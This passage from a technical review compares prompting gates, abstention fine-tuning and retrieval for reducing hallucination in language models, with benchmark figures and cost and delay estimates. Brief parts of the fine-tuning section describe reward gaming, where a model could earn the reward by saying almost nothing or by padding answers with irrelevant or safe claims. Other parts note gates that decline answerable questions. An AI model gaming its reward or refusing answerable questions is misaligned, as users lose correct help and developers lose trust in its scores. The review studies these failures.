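Part of this advantage comes from a badly placed threshold. A developer with labelled examples would find that the looser threshold from the first row scores better at λ = 2, and the threshold from the third row scores better at λ = 10. Switching to those thresholds would shrink the advantage to about 1 point at λ = 2 and 12 points at λ = 10. Training the decision directly still looks better when errors are heavily penalized. A gate that uses confidence ratings from a model that has not been fine-tuned would probably do worse than this one, since such ratings are often badly calibrated.

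The trained models can also run in sequence, from most to least cautious, with each passing on the problems it declines. On MATH, a sequence of all five answered 90.0% of problems correctly with an average of 1.58 calls, compared with 91.1% for a majority vote over 16 answers from the λ = 0 model. But the sequence answered the other 10.0% incorrectly, which undid most of the reduction in errors. Stopping before the least cautious model gave 88.5% right and 6.9% wrong, about the same as the λ = 1 model alone.

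### Checking answers against documents during training

Puzzles and exam questions have a single right answer that software can check. Ordinary requests often don't, so Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, score answers by comparing them with web pages. They call the score a binary retrieval-augmented reward, or Binary RAR:

r = 1 if the checker finds no contradiction between the answer and the documents, and r = 0 otherwise

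The training prompts come from real conversations with chatbots. For each prompt, the software stores up to ten relevant web pages in advance. During training, it picks the passages closest to the model's answer, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether the answer contradicts them. One false statement reduces the score of a long answer to 0, while "I don't know" scores 1. The model being trained never receives the documents, and it runs without them after training.

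A model could maximise this reward by saying almost nothing. To prevent that, the training objective subtracts β times a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the original model's. In one experiment, the model drifted into short, uninformative answers with β = 0.001 but not with β = 0.003. The main Qwen3-8B run used 0.001 without obvious harm, so the right value seems to vary between models.

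The table compares this reward with other ways of training Qwen3-8B. The last column averages ten tests of instruction following, knowledge, reasoning and coding.

| Training | Incorrect claims in long answers | Incorrect short answers | Average on ten skill tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 61.6 |
| On the most factual of eight answers | 60.9% | 60.2% | 61.2 |
| On pairs of better and worse answers | 53.4% | 57.2% | 61.2 |
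| Reward for the share of supported claims | 40.6% | 42.3% | 59.6 |
| Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 62.2 |

In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. This is much better targeted than most of the deletion methods described earlier. However, the checker detects only contradictions, so the model receives no penalty for a false claim that no stored page mentions.

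For short answers, the reported rate is a joint risk. On PopQA, the set of obscure factual questions used to test I-CALM, the published rates convert to these counts per 1,000 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 204 | 712 | 84 |
| After training | 180 | 268 | 552 |

After fine-tuning, the model avoided 444 wrong answers and lost only 24 right ones. Its accuracy when forced to guess was 20.2% before training and 20.6% after, so it did not learn more facts. The training acted like a very good gate, although about 60% of the answers the model still gave were wrong.

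Other skills held up well on average. The smaller Qwen3-4B also made far fewer errors, and its skill average fell only from 58.7 to 58.2. The reward for the share of supported claims did more damage, cutting Qwen3-8B's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, from 54.7 to 42.2. Chen and colleagues explain that a model can raise that share by adding irrelevant facts or making safe, general statements. They stopped training when a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any skill test, so they graded the model on the same tests that had helped choose it. This rule did not protect skills outside those ten tests.

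### The risk of training on new facts

Fine-tuning can also add information, for example by training a model on question-and-answer pairs about a company's staff. In 2024, Gekhman and colleagues reported that adding information this way can make a model hallucinate more. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarises their finding as a tendency to hallucinate that grows with the share of new knowledge in the training data. *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, a 2025 survey, says the increase may be linear.

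Later work has partly explained and fixed this. According to *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), learning new facts damages a model's existing knowledge of related facts. After a model learned that an invented city called "Bergadena" is in Greece, it made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Learning the same fact about a meaningless label, "Loc_fcfb42", had no such effect. In the same way, teaching a model that Lind runs one port could damage what it knows about who runs other ports.

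The paper proposes two remedies. If the model needs to learn the new facts, self-distillation keeps its outputs close to the original model's during training. If it only needs to learn a task, the developer can freeze some of the weights, which preserves the old facts but stops the model from retaining new ones.

### Reasoning training and abstention

Training for a different purpose can also weaken abstention. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested models on questions that lack necessary information, contain false assumptions or have no agreed answer. Training for reasoning made models more accurate on answerable questions but worse at declining unanswerable ones. In the open Tülu models, the harm came from the training stage that rewards verifiably correct answers. Larger models were no better at abstaining, but a carefully written system prompt helped.

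Reinforced Hesitation uses the same kind of training but adds a penalty for errors, and it produces more abstention. This suggests that the drop in abstention comes from the reward rather than from reasoning training itself. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also reports an intervention that made reasoning models decline more unanswerable questions and generate 30–50% less text on them, while accuracy on answerable questions stayed about the same in most settings. A developer who fine-tunes a model for mathematics or coding should still test abstention before and after, since accuracy scores will not show whether it has dropped.

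### How current models score

AA-Omniscience is a test of factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe how models answer without documents or tools, after an instruction to answer only if confident. The test reports two numbers that are easy to confuse:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

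net score = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. Selective risk divides the same number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model answered.

The latest version is Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score at 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 (48) and Claude Fable 5.1 (46). Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Carbon at 11%, although the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) calls Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate.

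The formulas make it possible to calculate the figures missing for two of these models:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or declined | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 10% | about 69% | 46 |

Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than Carbon but gives more than four times as many wrong answers. Carbon is the better choice if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about half the credit for a right one. Argon's accuracy must be below about 48%, because a higher accuracy would have put its net score in the top three.

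The hallucination rate alone can be misleading. An earlier version of the table, on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page, put MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, lowest at 1%. A model can get a rate that low by declining nearly every question. If it gets 30 of 1,000 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 960, its hallucination rate is 10/970, or about 1%, although a quarter of its answers are wrong. An expert model that gets 950 right and guesses wrongly on the other 50 has a rate of 100%. Their net scores, 2 and 90, rank them more sensibly.

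Net score also has a weakness, because a program that declines every question scores 0. Jackson and colleagues note that such a program would have ranked fourth among the 36 models they tested in 2025, when the best score was 4.8. Scores are now far higher, even though version 1.1 removed the questions that had become too easy.

Models with equal net scores can also differ greatly in how often they give wrong answers. Tom's Hardware's *Google Gemini 4 Argon* gives results from the earlier version of the test, in which Argon was right on 51% of questions with a hallucination rate of 15%, and GPT-6 Astra was right on 63% with a rate of 51%. Both net scores come to about 44, but Argon answered about 7% of the questions wrongly and Astra about 19%.

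None of these scores isolates the effect of abstention training. The models differ in how much they know as well as in how cautious they are, and Mohamadi and colleagues point out that the makers of leading reasoning models have not documented their reward functions.

### Choosing between training and a wrapper

| | Wrapper | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Text interface is often enough | Weights, or a provider's training service |
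| Changing the strictness | Move the threshold | Usually train again |
| Moving to a new model | Recalibrate the scores | Repeat the training and the skill tests |
| Undoing it | Switch it off | Restore the old weights |
| Side effects | Extra delay and blocked right answers | Possible changes to every kind of answer |

Many developers can't use the reward methods because they don't have enough access to the model. These methods require sampling from the model throughout training, scoring the answers and updating the weights. Chen and colleagues used eight H100 processors and ran four copies of the checking model. A customer who rents a model would need a provider that accepts custom rewards as well as training examples. But the trained model can abstain without extra calls, so training may be worth the cost for a busy service.

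A fine-tuned model is harder to maintain than a gate when the penalty for wrong answers changes. On MATH, when a wrong answer loses only 1 point, the model trained with λ = 10 scores 0.62 points per question, while the model trained with λ = 1 scores 0.82. A gate can adapt to a new penalty in seconds, but fine-tuning needs either another training run or a stored model for each penalty.

Restoring the old weights undoes fine-tuning completely, but it also removes anything useful the model learned in the same run. A gate is easier to correct in small steps, and it keeps the blocked draft, so developers can count how many right answers it withheld. When a fine-tuned model says "I don't know", developers have to ask again and force a guess to find out whether it could have answered correctly.

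Neither a gate nor abstention training would teach the model that Lind now runs the port. A developer could train that fact into the weights, but doing so might corrupt related facts, and the developer would have to train the model again when Lind leaves.

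## What retrieval adds that a wrapper cannot

Retrieval can give a model a new fact when a user asks for it, without retraining the model. The answer then depends on which documents the search returns and how the model uses them.

### A question about a recent event

*FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) introduced FreshQA, a set of 600 questions, many with answers that change over time. One asks which game most recently won the Spiel des Jahres, a German board game award. When the paper was written, the answer was Dorfromantik, the 2023 winner.

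A model whose training data ended in 2021 would have the same weights if another game had won in 2023 instead of Dorfromantik. Its replies would therefore follow the same pattern whatever checks a wrapper ran, and no gate or self-check could make it favour whichever game had won. At most, a wrapper can detect the words "most recently" and withhold the answer. A search can answer the question because its results would depend on which game won.

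An outdated answer can also be right by luck. When Vu and colleagues asked about the latest winner of the Emmy for best drama series, the answer was *Succession*, which had also won in 2020, so a model trained in 2021 could get it right. If the model is equally confident about the old Emmy winner and the old board game winner, no score based on its confidence can separate the answer that is still correct from the one that is now wrong.

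### FreshPrompt

Vu and colleagues used FreshQA to test FreshPrompt, an early method for adding search results to a prompt:

1. Send the user's question, unchanged, to Google.
2. Collect text from the results, including Google's answer box and related questions, with the source and date of each piece.
3. Sort the pieces from oldest to newest and keep the ten most recent.
4. Put them in the prompt after five worked examples that show how to reason from dated evidence to an answer.

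The test took place in April 2023. Under strict scoring, an answer earned credit only if every claim in it was accurate and up to date.

| FreshQA questions | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 with FreshPrompt |
|---|---|---|
| All | 28.6% | 75.6% |
| Answer never changes | 64.3% | 94.4% |
| Answer changes within a year | 12.0% | 59.2% |
| Needs knowledge from 2022 or later | 8.1% | 70.2% |
| Contains a false premise | 33.9% | 71.0% |

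Overall, strict accuracy rose by 47 percentage points. Under relaxed scoring, which considers only the main answer, it rose by 31.4 points, from 46.4% to 77.8%. The other 15.6 points of the strict gain come from a drop in answers that had the right main point but included something false or outdated.

The worked examples may account for part of the gain, but the evidence mattered. With the same number of examples, accuracy rose from 61.4% with one piece of evidence to 77.6% with fifteen. The model also contributed, since Google's answer box or top result alone was right only 39.6% of the time.

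### Wrong, outdated and misread sources

A search can return a document that only looks relevant. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) asked Lexis+ AI, a legal research tool that uses retrieval, for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten. The tool returned a real case by a different judge, probably because the case mentioned a plaintiff called William Luther and used the word "judge" many times.

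They tested three commercial tools on 202 legal questions in spring 2024 and graded the responses by hand. They counted a response as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. An incomplete response was either a refusal or an answer without proper citations. The last column leaves out the incomplete responses.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among complete answers |
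|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 18% | about 47% |

LexisNexis advertised hallucination-free linked citations, which is true only in the sense that the links lead to real documents. All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without documents. However, GPT-4's prompt included an instruction not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which probably increased its errors.

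These figures are too old to describe current products, and LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon after the test. In a more recent study of over-searching by Xie and colleagues (2026), models with a search tool still failed on nearly a third of answerable questions on average.

Some of the legal errors came from outdated law. When asked about the "undue burden" standard in abortion cases, Lexis+ AI relied on *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. The case it cited described *Casey* but had not itself been overturned, so a check on whether the cited case was still valid would have passed the answer. A faithfulness check might have passed it too, because the answer matched the source.

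Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool adds citations after writing the answer and omits cases that Westlaw's database flags as overruled. If so, this omission hides the source of a claim that is especially likely to be false.

In other answers, the tool cited the right document but misstated its contents. It wrote that the Supreme Court in *Robers v. United States* treated collateral from a fraudulent loan as a return of part of the money, when the court had held the opposite. In another answer, it presented a company's announcement as a court's view.

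These failures need different fixes, and Huang suggests three tests to tell them apart. If putting a verified passage straight into the prompt corrects the answer, the search was probably at fault. If the model repeats a plausible false passage put in place of the verified one, it relies on documents too readily. If moving the verified passage to another position changes the answer, the model sometimes fails to use good evidence.

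### Conflicts between documents and memory

Retrieval can also spoil an answer that the model would have got right from memory. Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Astute RAG* (a different Wang from the study of stated penalties), collected ten web passages for each of about 1,000 questions. Roughly 70% of the passages did not directly contain the right answer. These are the accuracies for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the paper's own method, Astute RAG, in the last column:

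| Questions | No documents | Ordinary retrieval | Astute RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (real search queries) | 47.1% | 44.4% | 52.2% |
| TriviaQA | 82.0% | 76.7% | 84.1% |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 50.4% | 58.0% | 60.1% |
| PopQA (obscure facts) | 29.8% | 36.0% | 44.4% |
| All | 54.5% | 55.5% | 61.7% |

Ordinary retrieval helped on specialist and obscure questions but lowered accuracy on the other two sets, for an overall gain of 1 point. On 19.2% of questions, the model was right only with the documents or only without them, and the answer with documents was the right one in 52.6% of these cases. Per 1,000 questions, retrieval therefore corrected about 101 answers and spoiled about 91. A system that always picked the right answer whenever only one was right would reach about 64.6% accuracy.

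Astute RAG is a wrapper that tries to make this choice:

1. The model writes a passage from memory, or none if it has no reliable information. Claude wrote one for 69% of questions.
2. The model receives this passage and the retrieved ones, each labelled with its source. It groups those that agree, separates those that conflict and discards irrelevant ones.
3. It proposes an answer for each group and chooses the most reliable. According to *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025), it considers the source, confirmation across sources, frequency, thoroughness and its own confidence.

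One question was who plays David in *Alvin and the Chipmunks*. The model's own passage wrongly named Zachary Levi, but four retrieved documents named Jason Lee, and the system chose Lee.

When exactly one of the two answers was right, Astute RAG chose it about 80% of the time. In a test where all the retrieved passages were unhelpful, ordinary retrieval lowered Claude's accuracy by more than 50 points, while Astute RAG kept it close to what it was without documents. Astute RAG runs no further searches, so its advantage over ordinary retrieval comes from making better use of the same documents and the model's memory.

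Wang and colleagues also tested whether the source labels matter, in an experiment whose scores match their main results for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Adding the labels raised accuracy by 2.1 points on Natural Questions, lowered it by 0.7 points on TriviaQA, and raised it by 0.6 points overall. They conclude that labels help, but the published percentages fit a total of 1,042 questions, so the overall gain is only six more right answers, which could easily be chance.

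Agreement among documents can also mislead. Huang points out that several retrieved documents may be copies of one article. If three business directories copied the port authority's 2023 report, a search could return three passages that name Ortiz and only one that names Lind.

### When the documents do not contain the answer

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) separated questions by whether the retrieved text held enough information to answer them. They call the context sufficient if it supports a plausible answer, even a false one. The port authority's 2023 report might therefore count as sufficient, because it names a director.

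Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one example, correctly classified whether the context was sufficient to answer the question in 93% of 115 difficult hand-labelled cases. When Joren and colleagues applied it to Musique, a set of questions that combine several facts, it judged the context insufficient for 55.4% of them. Better search could fix many of these cases, but it alone would not be enough, because the models they tested also gave wrong answers when the context was sufficient.

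When the context was insufficient, the models often answered incorrectly instead of abstaining. Adding documents cut Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate from 100% to 18.6% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 84.1% to 52%, but GPT-4o's only from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of this decline is desirable, because documents let a model answer questions it could not answer before, but it is harmful when the documents lack the answer and the model guesses.

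The leading models still got 35% to 62% of questions right when the context was insufficient, so the obvious gate, which blocks every such answer, would also block many correct ones. The models could answer some questions without the documents or by filling a gap in them, and some were yes/no questions that were easy to guess. By the break-even rule, blocking all these answers is worthwhile only if the penalty for a wrong answer is above about 0.5 when 35% are right, or about 1.6 when 62% are right. The penalty has to be higher still if the model already declines some of the questions.

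Joren and colleagues therefore built a gate that combines sufficiency with confidence:

1. A smaller model labels the context as sufficient or insufficient.
2. The answering model estimates the probability that its answer is right. For the commercial models, it did this in text, so the method needed no log probabilities.
3. A logistic regression, a simple statistical model fitted to labelled examples, turns the two signals into one score.
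4. The gate blocks answers that score below a threshold.

For Gemini, GPT and Gemma models, the share of given answers that were correct was 2–10% higher with this gate than with one that used confidence alone. On HotpotQA, the gain was over 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro when the gate answered about 70% of the questions, and over 10% for Gemma 27B, but only at the gate's strictest setting. For Gemma on Musique, where the model's accuracy was just 18.4%, the sufficiency label added nothing, and its regression weight was zero.

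The same label could also trigger another search for the missing document, which Joren and colleagues suggest but did not test.

### Retrieval and gates in one system

Haque, Mehdi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval*, combined several searches and gates around Llama 3.1 8B:

1. The model answers from memory, splits the answer into claims and scores its confidence in them. If the score reaches a threshold, such as 70, the system releases the answer without searching.
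2. Otherwise, the system identifies the subject and searches trusted sources for it.
3. The model discards irrelevant documents, writes a new answer from the rest and scores how well they support each claim. The system releases the answer if it reaches the threshold.
4. If no useful documents remain or the score is too low, the system repeats the process with a general web search. If that fails too, it apologises and gives no answer.

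A larger model, Gemma 3 27B, then compared the system's responses with those of Llama alone:

| Benchmark | System preferred | Tie | Llama alone preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeQA (who held a post at a given time) | 72 | 10 | 4 |
| MMLU Global Facts (statistics) | 39 | 8 | 3 |
| FreshQA | 97 | 37 | 16 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 82 | 56 | 12 |
| HaluEval (general questions) | 75 | 45 | 30 |

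The system did best on specific dates and figures, which a small model is unlikely to remember. That fits the earlier results for obscure questions. But the table shows a judge's preferences, so we can't tell from it how many responses were true. Haque and colleagues also did not test retrieval without the gates, so retrieval alone could explain all of the improvement.

Two of the rows have further problems. The TimeQA row leaves out 64 of the 150 questions, which got no response because the search service's quota ran out. Including them would lower the system's win rate from 83.7% to 48%. On FreshQA, the paper counts 116 of the 150 responses as correct denials but reports that only 39% of the questions, or about 58, had false or unresolved premises. It does not explain the difference. If the system refused many questions that had answers, the judge may have rewarded false abstentions.

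The final gate also let through many unsupported claims. The retrieved documents supported 79% to 86% of the claims in factual answers on four benchmarks and 67% on the fifth, MMLU Global Facts. Haque and colleagues attribute the lower figure partly to small differences in units or dates between sources and answers. The first gate can also let through a confident misconception without a search. It skipped the search on 20% of the HaluEval questions, but Haque and colleagues do not report how many of those answers were right.

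Retrieval also created some errors. When asked about Lionel Messi's second World Cup win, the system found reports of his 2022 win and confirmed a second title, although he had won only one. The answer could be false even if every claim about 2022 matched the documents. Haque and colleagues recommend checking whether a question's premise is true before searching.

### Comparing prompting, retrieval and fine-tuning

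A fair comparison would apply all three approaches to the same model and questions, and count right, wrong and withheld answers. Joren and colleagues come close because they tested retrieval, a gate and fine-tuning on similar questions. But they tested the gate on Gemini, GPT and Gemma models, and the model they name in their fine-tuning results is Mistral 3. After fine-tuning, Mistral could abstain more often, but then it gave fewer right answers. Fine-tuned models gave more right answers in many cases, but they still hallucinated more often than they abstained. These results aren't enough to rank a gate against fine-tuning.

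Vu and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison of retrieval and prompting. They gave GPT-3.5 search results, then added an instruction to check whether the question's premise was valid:

| GPT-3.5 on FreshQA, strict accuracy | Valid premise | False premise |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 26.1% | 25.8% |
| With FreshPrompt | 62.5% | 36.3% |
| With FreshPrompt and the instruction | 27.1% | 59.7% |

FreshPrompt raised accuracy on both false-premise and valid-premise questions, while the instruction raised it on false-premise questions but lowered it on valid-premise ones. With GPT-4, the instruction lowered accuracy on valid-premise questions much less, from 77.1% to 74.2%, and raised it on false-premise questions from 71.0% to 77.4%.

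PopQA makes a rough comparison of all three approaches possible, because separate studies used it to test each one. The table gives right answers per 1,000 questions:

| Approach | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-CALM prompt | GPT-5 mini | 453 | 364 |
| Fine-tuning with Binary RAR | Qwen3-8B | 204 | 180 |
| Ordinary retrieval | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 298 | 360 |

Only retrieval increased the number of right answers, and it did so on all four models that Wang and colleagues tested. This is expected, since the prompt and the fine-tuning mainly led the models to decline. But the comparison can't show which approach prevents the most hallucination, because the models and question samples differ and the retrieval study reports accuracy without separating wrong answers from refusals.

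The main practical differences are:

| | Control layer | Fine-tuning | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The prompt, or which answers reach the user | The model's weights | The documents in the prompt |
| Evidence added | None, unless the layer consults an outside source | None at run time, though training can add facts | New text for each request |
| Preparation needed | None for a simple instruction, labelled answers for a reliable threshold | Training data or a reward, and tests of other skills | A search service or document collection |
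| Typical failure | Releases errors that the model repeats and withholds right answers | Declines too often or damages related knowledge | Finds a wrong, outdated or conflicting document, or the model misreads a good one |

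## What the layers cost in money and delay

Most of the cost of fine-tuning comes before the first request, while a wrapper adds to the cost of every request. That added cost comes mainly from extra model calls, which also make users wait.

### Calls, tokens and seconds

Providers usually charge one price for the tokens a model reads and a higher one for the tokens it writes. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, therefore calculate the price of a call as

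price = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

Suppose the port question and its attached report come to 1,000 tokens, the draft has 200, and an output token costs five times as much as an input token. Each call takes 0.5 seconds to start and then produces 100 tokens a second. A plain answer takes 2.5 seconds, and its price is 1 unit. With these invented figures, the layers compare as follows:

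| Layer | Extra calls | Extra tokens read / written | Extra price | Answer ready after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention instruction | 0 | 30 / 0 | 0.015 | 2.5 s |
| Five more samples, all at once | 5 | 5,000 / 1,000 | 5.0 | 2.5 s or more |
| Paraphrase check | 2 | 1,100 / 220 | 1.1 | 3.2 s |
| Chain-of-Verification, four questions | 6 | 6,600 / 400 | 4.3 | 7.1 s |
| Small classifier | 0 | – | 0.01 | 2.6 s |
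| Search | 0 | 2,000 / 0 | 1.0, plus the search fee | 3.0 s |

The classifier needs little computation because it is small. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) estimates that a model with P parameters uses 2PT operations to process T tokens. By that estimate, a classifier with 0.4 billion parameters uses about 0.6% as many operations per token as a model with 70 billion.

Using a large model as a judge costs more. In *HalluJudge* (2026), which checks comments on computer code, one judgement took about 3,000 input tokens and 85 output tokens. At the prices above, input would account for nearly 90% of the cost, so shortening the judge's instructions would save more than shortening its verdict.

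### Work and waiting time

Five extra samples cost more than Chain-of-Verification in this example but can finish much sooner, because they run alongside the draft. In Chain-of-Verification, the draft (2.5 seconds), questions (1.3), answers (0.8) and revision (2.5) are generated in sequence, and only the four answers can run in parallel with one another.

Running calls in parallel still means waiting for the slowest one. If one call in ten takes more than 5 seconds, and delays are independent, 47% of groups of six calls will take more than 5 seconds (1 − 0.9⁶). Using the first five answers to arrive would cut this to 11%.

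Parallel sampling also slows down when the hardware is full. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, timed a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on competition mathematics, using one H100 processor. They then checked its drafts with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that scored each one, and separately with a 32-billion-parameter model that wrote out its reasoning about each draft twice.

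| Drafts | Writing them | Checking with the scoring model | Checking with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 273 s | 0.05 s | 552 s |
| 4 | 288 s | 0.21 s | 657 s |
| 32 | 1,434 s | 1.66 s | 3,424 s |

Four drafts took only 6% longer than one, but 32 took more than five times as long. These problems need very long answers, so the times are little help in estimating the delay for a short factual question. The large gap between the two checkers is more likely to hold for short questions, because a checker that writes its reasoning must produce many tokens one after another.

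### Detectors and other small layers

Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, timed detectors on 2,700 RAGTruth answers using one A100 processor. LettuceDetect is a fine-tuned classifier that marks unsupported words. A Grounding Probe passes the finished answer and its source through a separate open-weight model and reads that model's hidden states, so it works on answers from a rented model.

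| Detector | Delay per answer | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect, large version | 81 ms | 0.864 |
| Grounding Probe, 3 billion parameters | 60 ms | 0.879 |
| Grounding Probe, 14 billion parameters | 198 ms | 0.894 |
| LettuceDetect and the 14-billion probe | At least 198 ms | 0.924 |

The last delay assumes that both detectors run at once without slowing each other down. When Rathmayr and colleagues ran two detectors together, the pair took 1.33 times as long as it would have without any slowdown, which would bring the combined delay to about 260 ms. Combining detectors still improved accuracy more than enlarging the probe did.

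HaluGate's three small models run on an ordinary processor (CPU). vLLM reports a median delay of 76 ms and an upper figure of 162 ms, which is the sum of the 99th-percentile times for the separate steps. Long documents can take longer, and vLLM reports about 125 ms for detection with 4,000 tokens of context and 365 ms with 16,000.

Layers that call a language model are slower. The prompt-repair tool that Shim and colleagues built added an average of 0.95 seconds and 1.4 specialist calls per request, with a 3-billion-parameter model on a server handling one request at a time. *HalluDetect* (2025) reports that checking legal conversations used 2.52 times as many tokens as the plain chatbot, but it estimates running time from an assumed speed.

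### Checking a draft before showing it

Chatbots usually show text as the model writes it. In the example, the user can start reading after 0.5 seconds, although the answer takes 2.5 seconds to finish. A gate that checks the whole draft holds back all the text until the check is done. With the small classifier, the user sees nothing for 2.6 seconds, even though the classifier takes only 0.1 seconds to run.

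vLLM calls HaluGate's delay negligible beside the 5 to 30 seconds that a model typically takes to answer. That is true if the user would have waited for the full answer anyway. For someone used to reading along, the gate adds nearly the whole 5 to 30 seconds. Even a warning in the response headers causes this wait, because headers go out before the text.

A developer could check and release one sentence at a time, but the wrapper could not take back a sentence if a later one revealed a problem. The wrapper could also show the draft immediately and add a warning afterwards, but the user may already have acted on the draft. Abstention instructions and routers that read only the question avoid both problems because they act before the model starts writing.

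### Checking only some requests

Suppose an answer costs 1 unit, a router costs 0.01 and a check costs 4, which is close to the price of Chain-of-Verification above. Checking every request costs 1 + 4 = 5 units per request. If the router flags 20% of requests for checking, the average is

1 + 0.01 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.81 units

That is 64% less. The average delay also falls, but it is spread unevenly. If the check takes 4.6 seconds, one user in five waits the full 4.6 seconds, which adds about 0.9 seconds to the average request.

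The formula should use the cost of checking flagged requests, which may be above average. Dip, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Think Again or Think Longer?*, used a router to decide which mathematics answers a 4-billion-parameter model should check. The router flagged 48.2% of the problems in MATH500 but saved only 26.8% of the checking tokens, so flagged problems took about 52% more tokens to check than average. If checking a flagged request in the example cost 6 units instead of 4, the routed average would rise to 2.21.

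Routing also misses some errors. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, the router flags 200 requests, and the check blocks 10% of the right answers it receives. The detection rates are the same as before, 90% for the router and 70% for the check.

| Per 1,000 requests | Check everything | Check flagged requests |
|---|---|---|
| Cost beyond the answers | 4,000 units | 810 units |
| Wrong answers blocked | 70 | 63 |
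| Right answers blocked | 90 | 11 |

Checking the other 800 requests would block seven more wrong answers, at about 456 units each, but also 79 more right answers. If a unit is one cent and each wrong answer does $9 of harm, the checks would cost $4.56 per error blocked, less than the harm prevented. But if each right answer is worth $1, the developer would lose $79 to prevent $63 of harm, even before paying for the computing.

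### Spending the same budget another way

Some of a wrapper's apparent benefit may come from the extra computing it uses. Huang recommends reporting extra calls and tokens, separating calibration costs from running costs, and comparing methods at the same coverage or delay where possible.

In a useful comparison, Dip and colleagues allowed the model a longer first attempt and did no checking. The token counts are averages per problem and include prompts and answers.

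| Policy | MATH500: accuracy | MATH500: tokens | GSM8K: accuracy | GSM8K: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt, limit of 4,096 tokens | 59.0% | 4,313 | 93.4% | 1,180 |
| Check every answer | 75.5% | 8,125 | 93.4% | 2,932 |
| Check selected answers | 76.3% | 7,104 | 94.5% | 1,335 |
| First attempt, limit of 8,192 tokens | 76.0% | 5,124 | 94.5% | 1,157 |

Raising the output token limit achieved about the same accuracy as selective checking, with 28% fewer tokens on MATH500. Many of the original failures were answers cut off at the limit, and checking helped by letting the model finish them. On GSM8K, the model used fewer tokens with the higher limit than with the lower one, because fewer unfinished attempts needed another call to extract an answer.

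On common-sense questions, checking every answer more than doubled token use and lowered accuracy from 76.5% to 72.3%. Taking five samples raised accuracy to 78.4% but used about five times as many tokens as a single attempt.

Montgomery and colleagues also found that written checks were a poor choice when time was short. With 13.8 minutes per problem, voting weighted by the small scoring model was 15.3 percentage points more accurate than a method using written checks. Written checks did better only above 22.5 minutes. With 32 drafts, plain voting raised accuracy from 51.9% to 66.6%, and using the scoring model raised it to 69.1%, so most of the gain came from sampling. They also cite *When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025), where written checks needed up to eight times as much computing to match plain voting.

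Counting input tokens can change the result of a comparison. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026), checking a mathematical solution used about as many output tokens as 8 new attempts, but about as many total tokens (input plus output) as 19. The checker was right on 92 of the 105 answers it accepted across three runs, while voting was right on 29 of 35. That difference of about 5 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

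*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) reports that, at every token budget shown, checking a solution by splitting it into parts, proposing errors and validating them worked at least as well as repeatedly judging the whole solution.

All these tests use reasoning problems with definite answers. They show why a developer should compare a wrapper with extra samples or a longer first attempt, but they do not show which best reduces factual hallucination.

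### Costs outside computing

Zellinger and Thomson put all the costs of a request on one scale:

expected cost = computing + price of delay × seconds + price of error × joint risk + price of abstention × share withheld

Computing is often the smallest part of the cost. A request costs an estimated $0.01 to $0.10, even with the leading reasoning models of 2025. A wrong medical diagnosis costs an estimated $333 or so, based on malpractice payouts, though the same source also rounds this up to $1,000. Both diagnosis figures are probably too low, because they leave out harm to patients who never sue.

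The earlier gate blocks 210 wrong answers and 70 right ones out of 1,000. At one cent per unit, generating the 1,000 answers costs $10 and checking them costs $40. Refusing the blocked requests loses $70 worth of right answers. Sending all 280 to an employee at $2 each would cost $560, 14 times as much as the checks.

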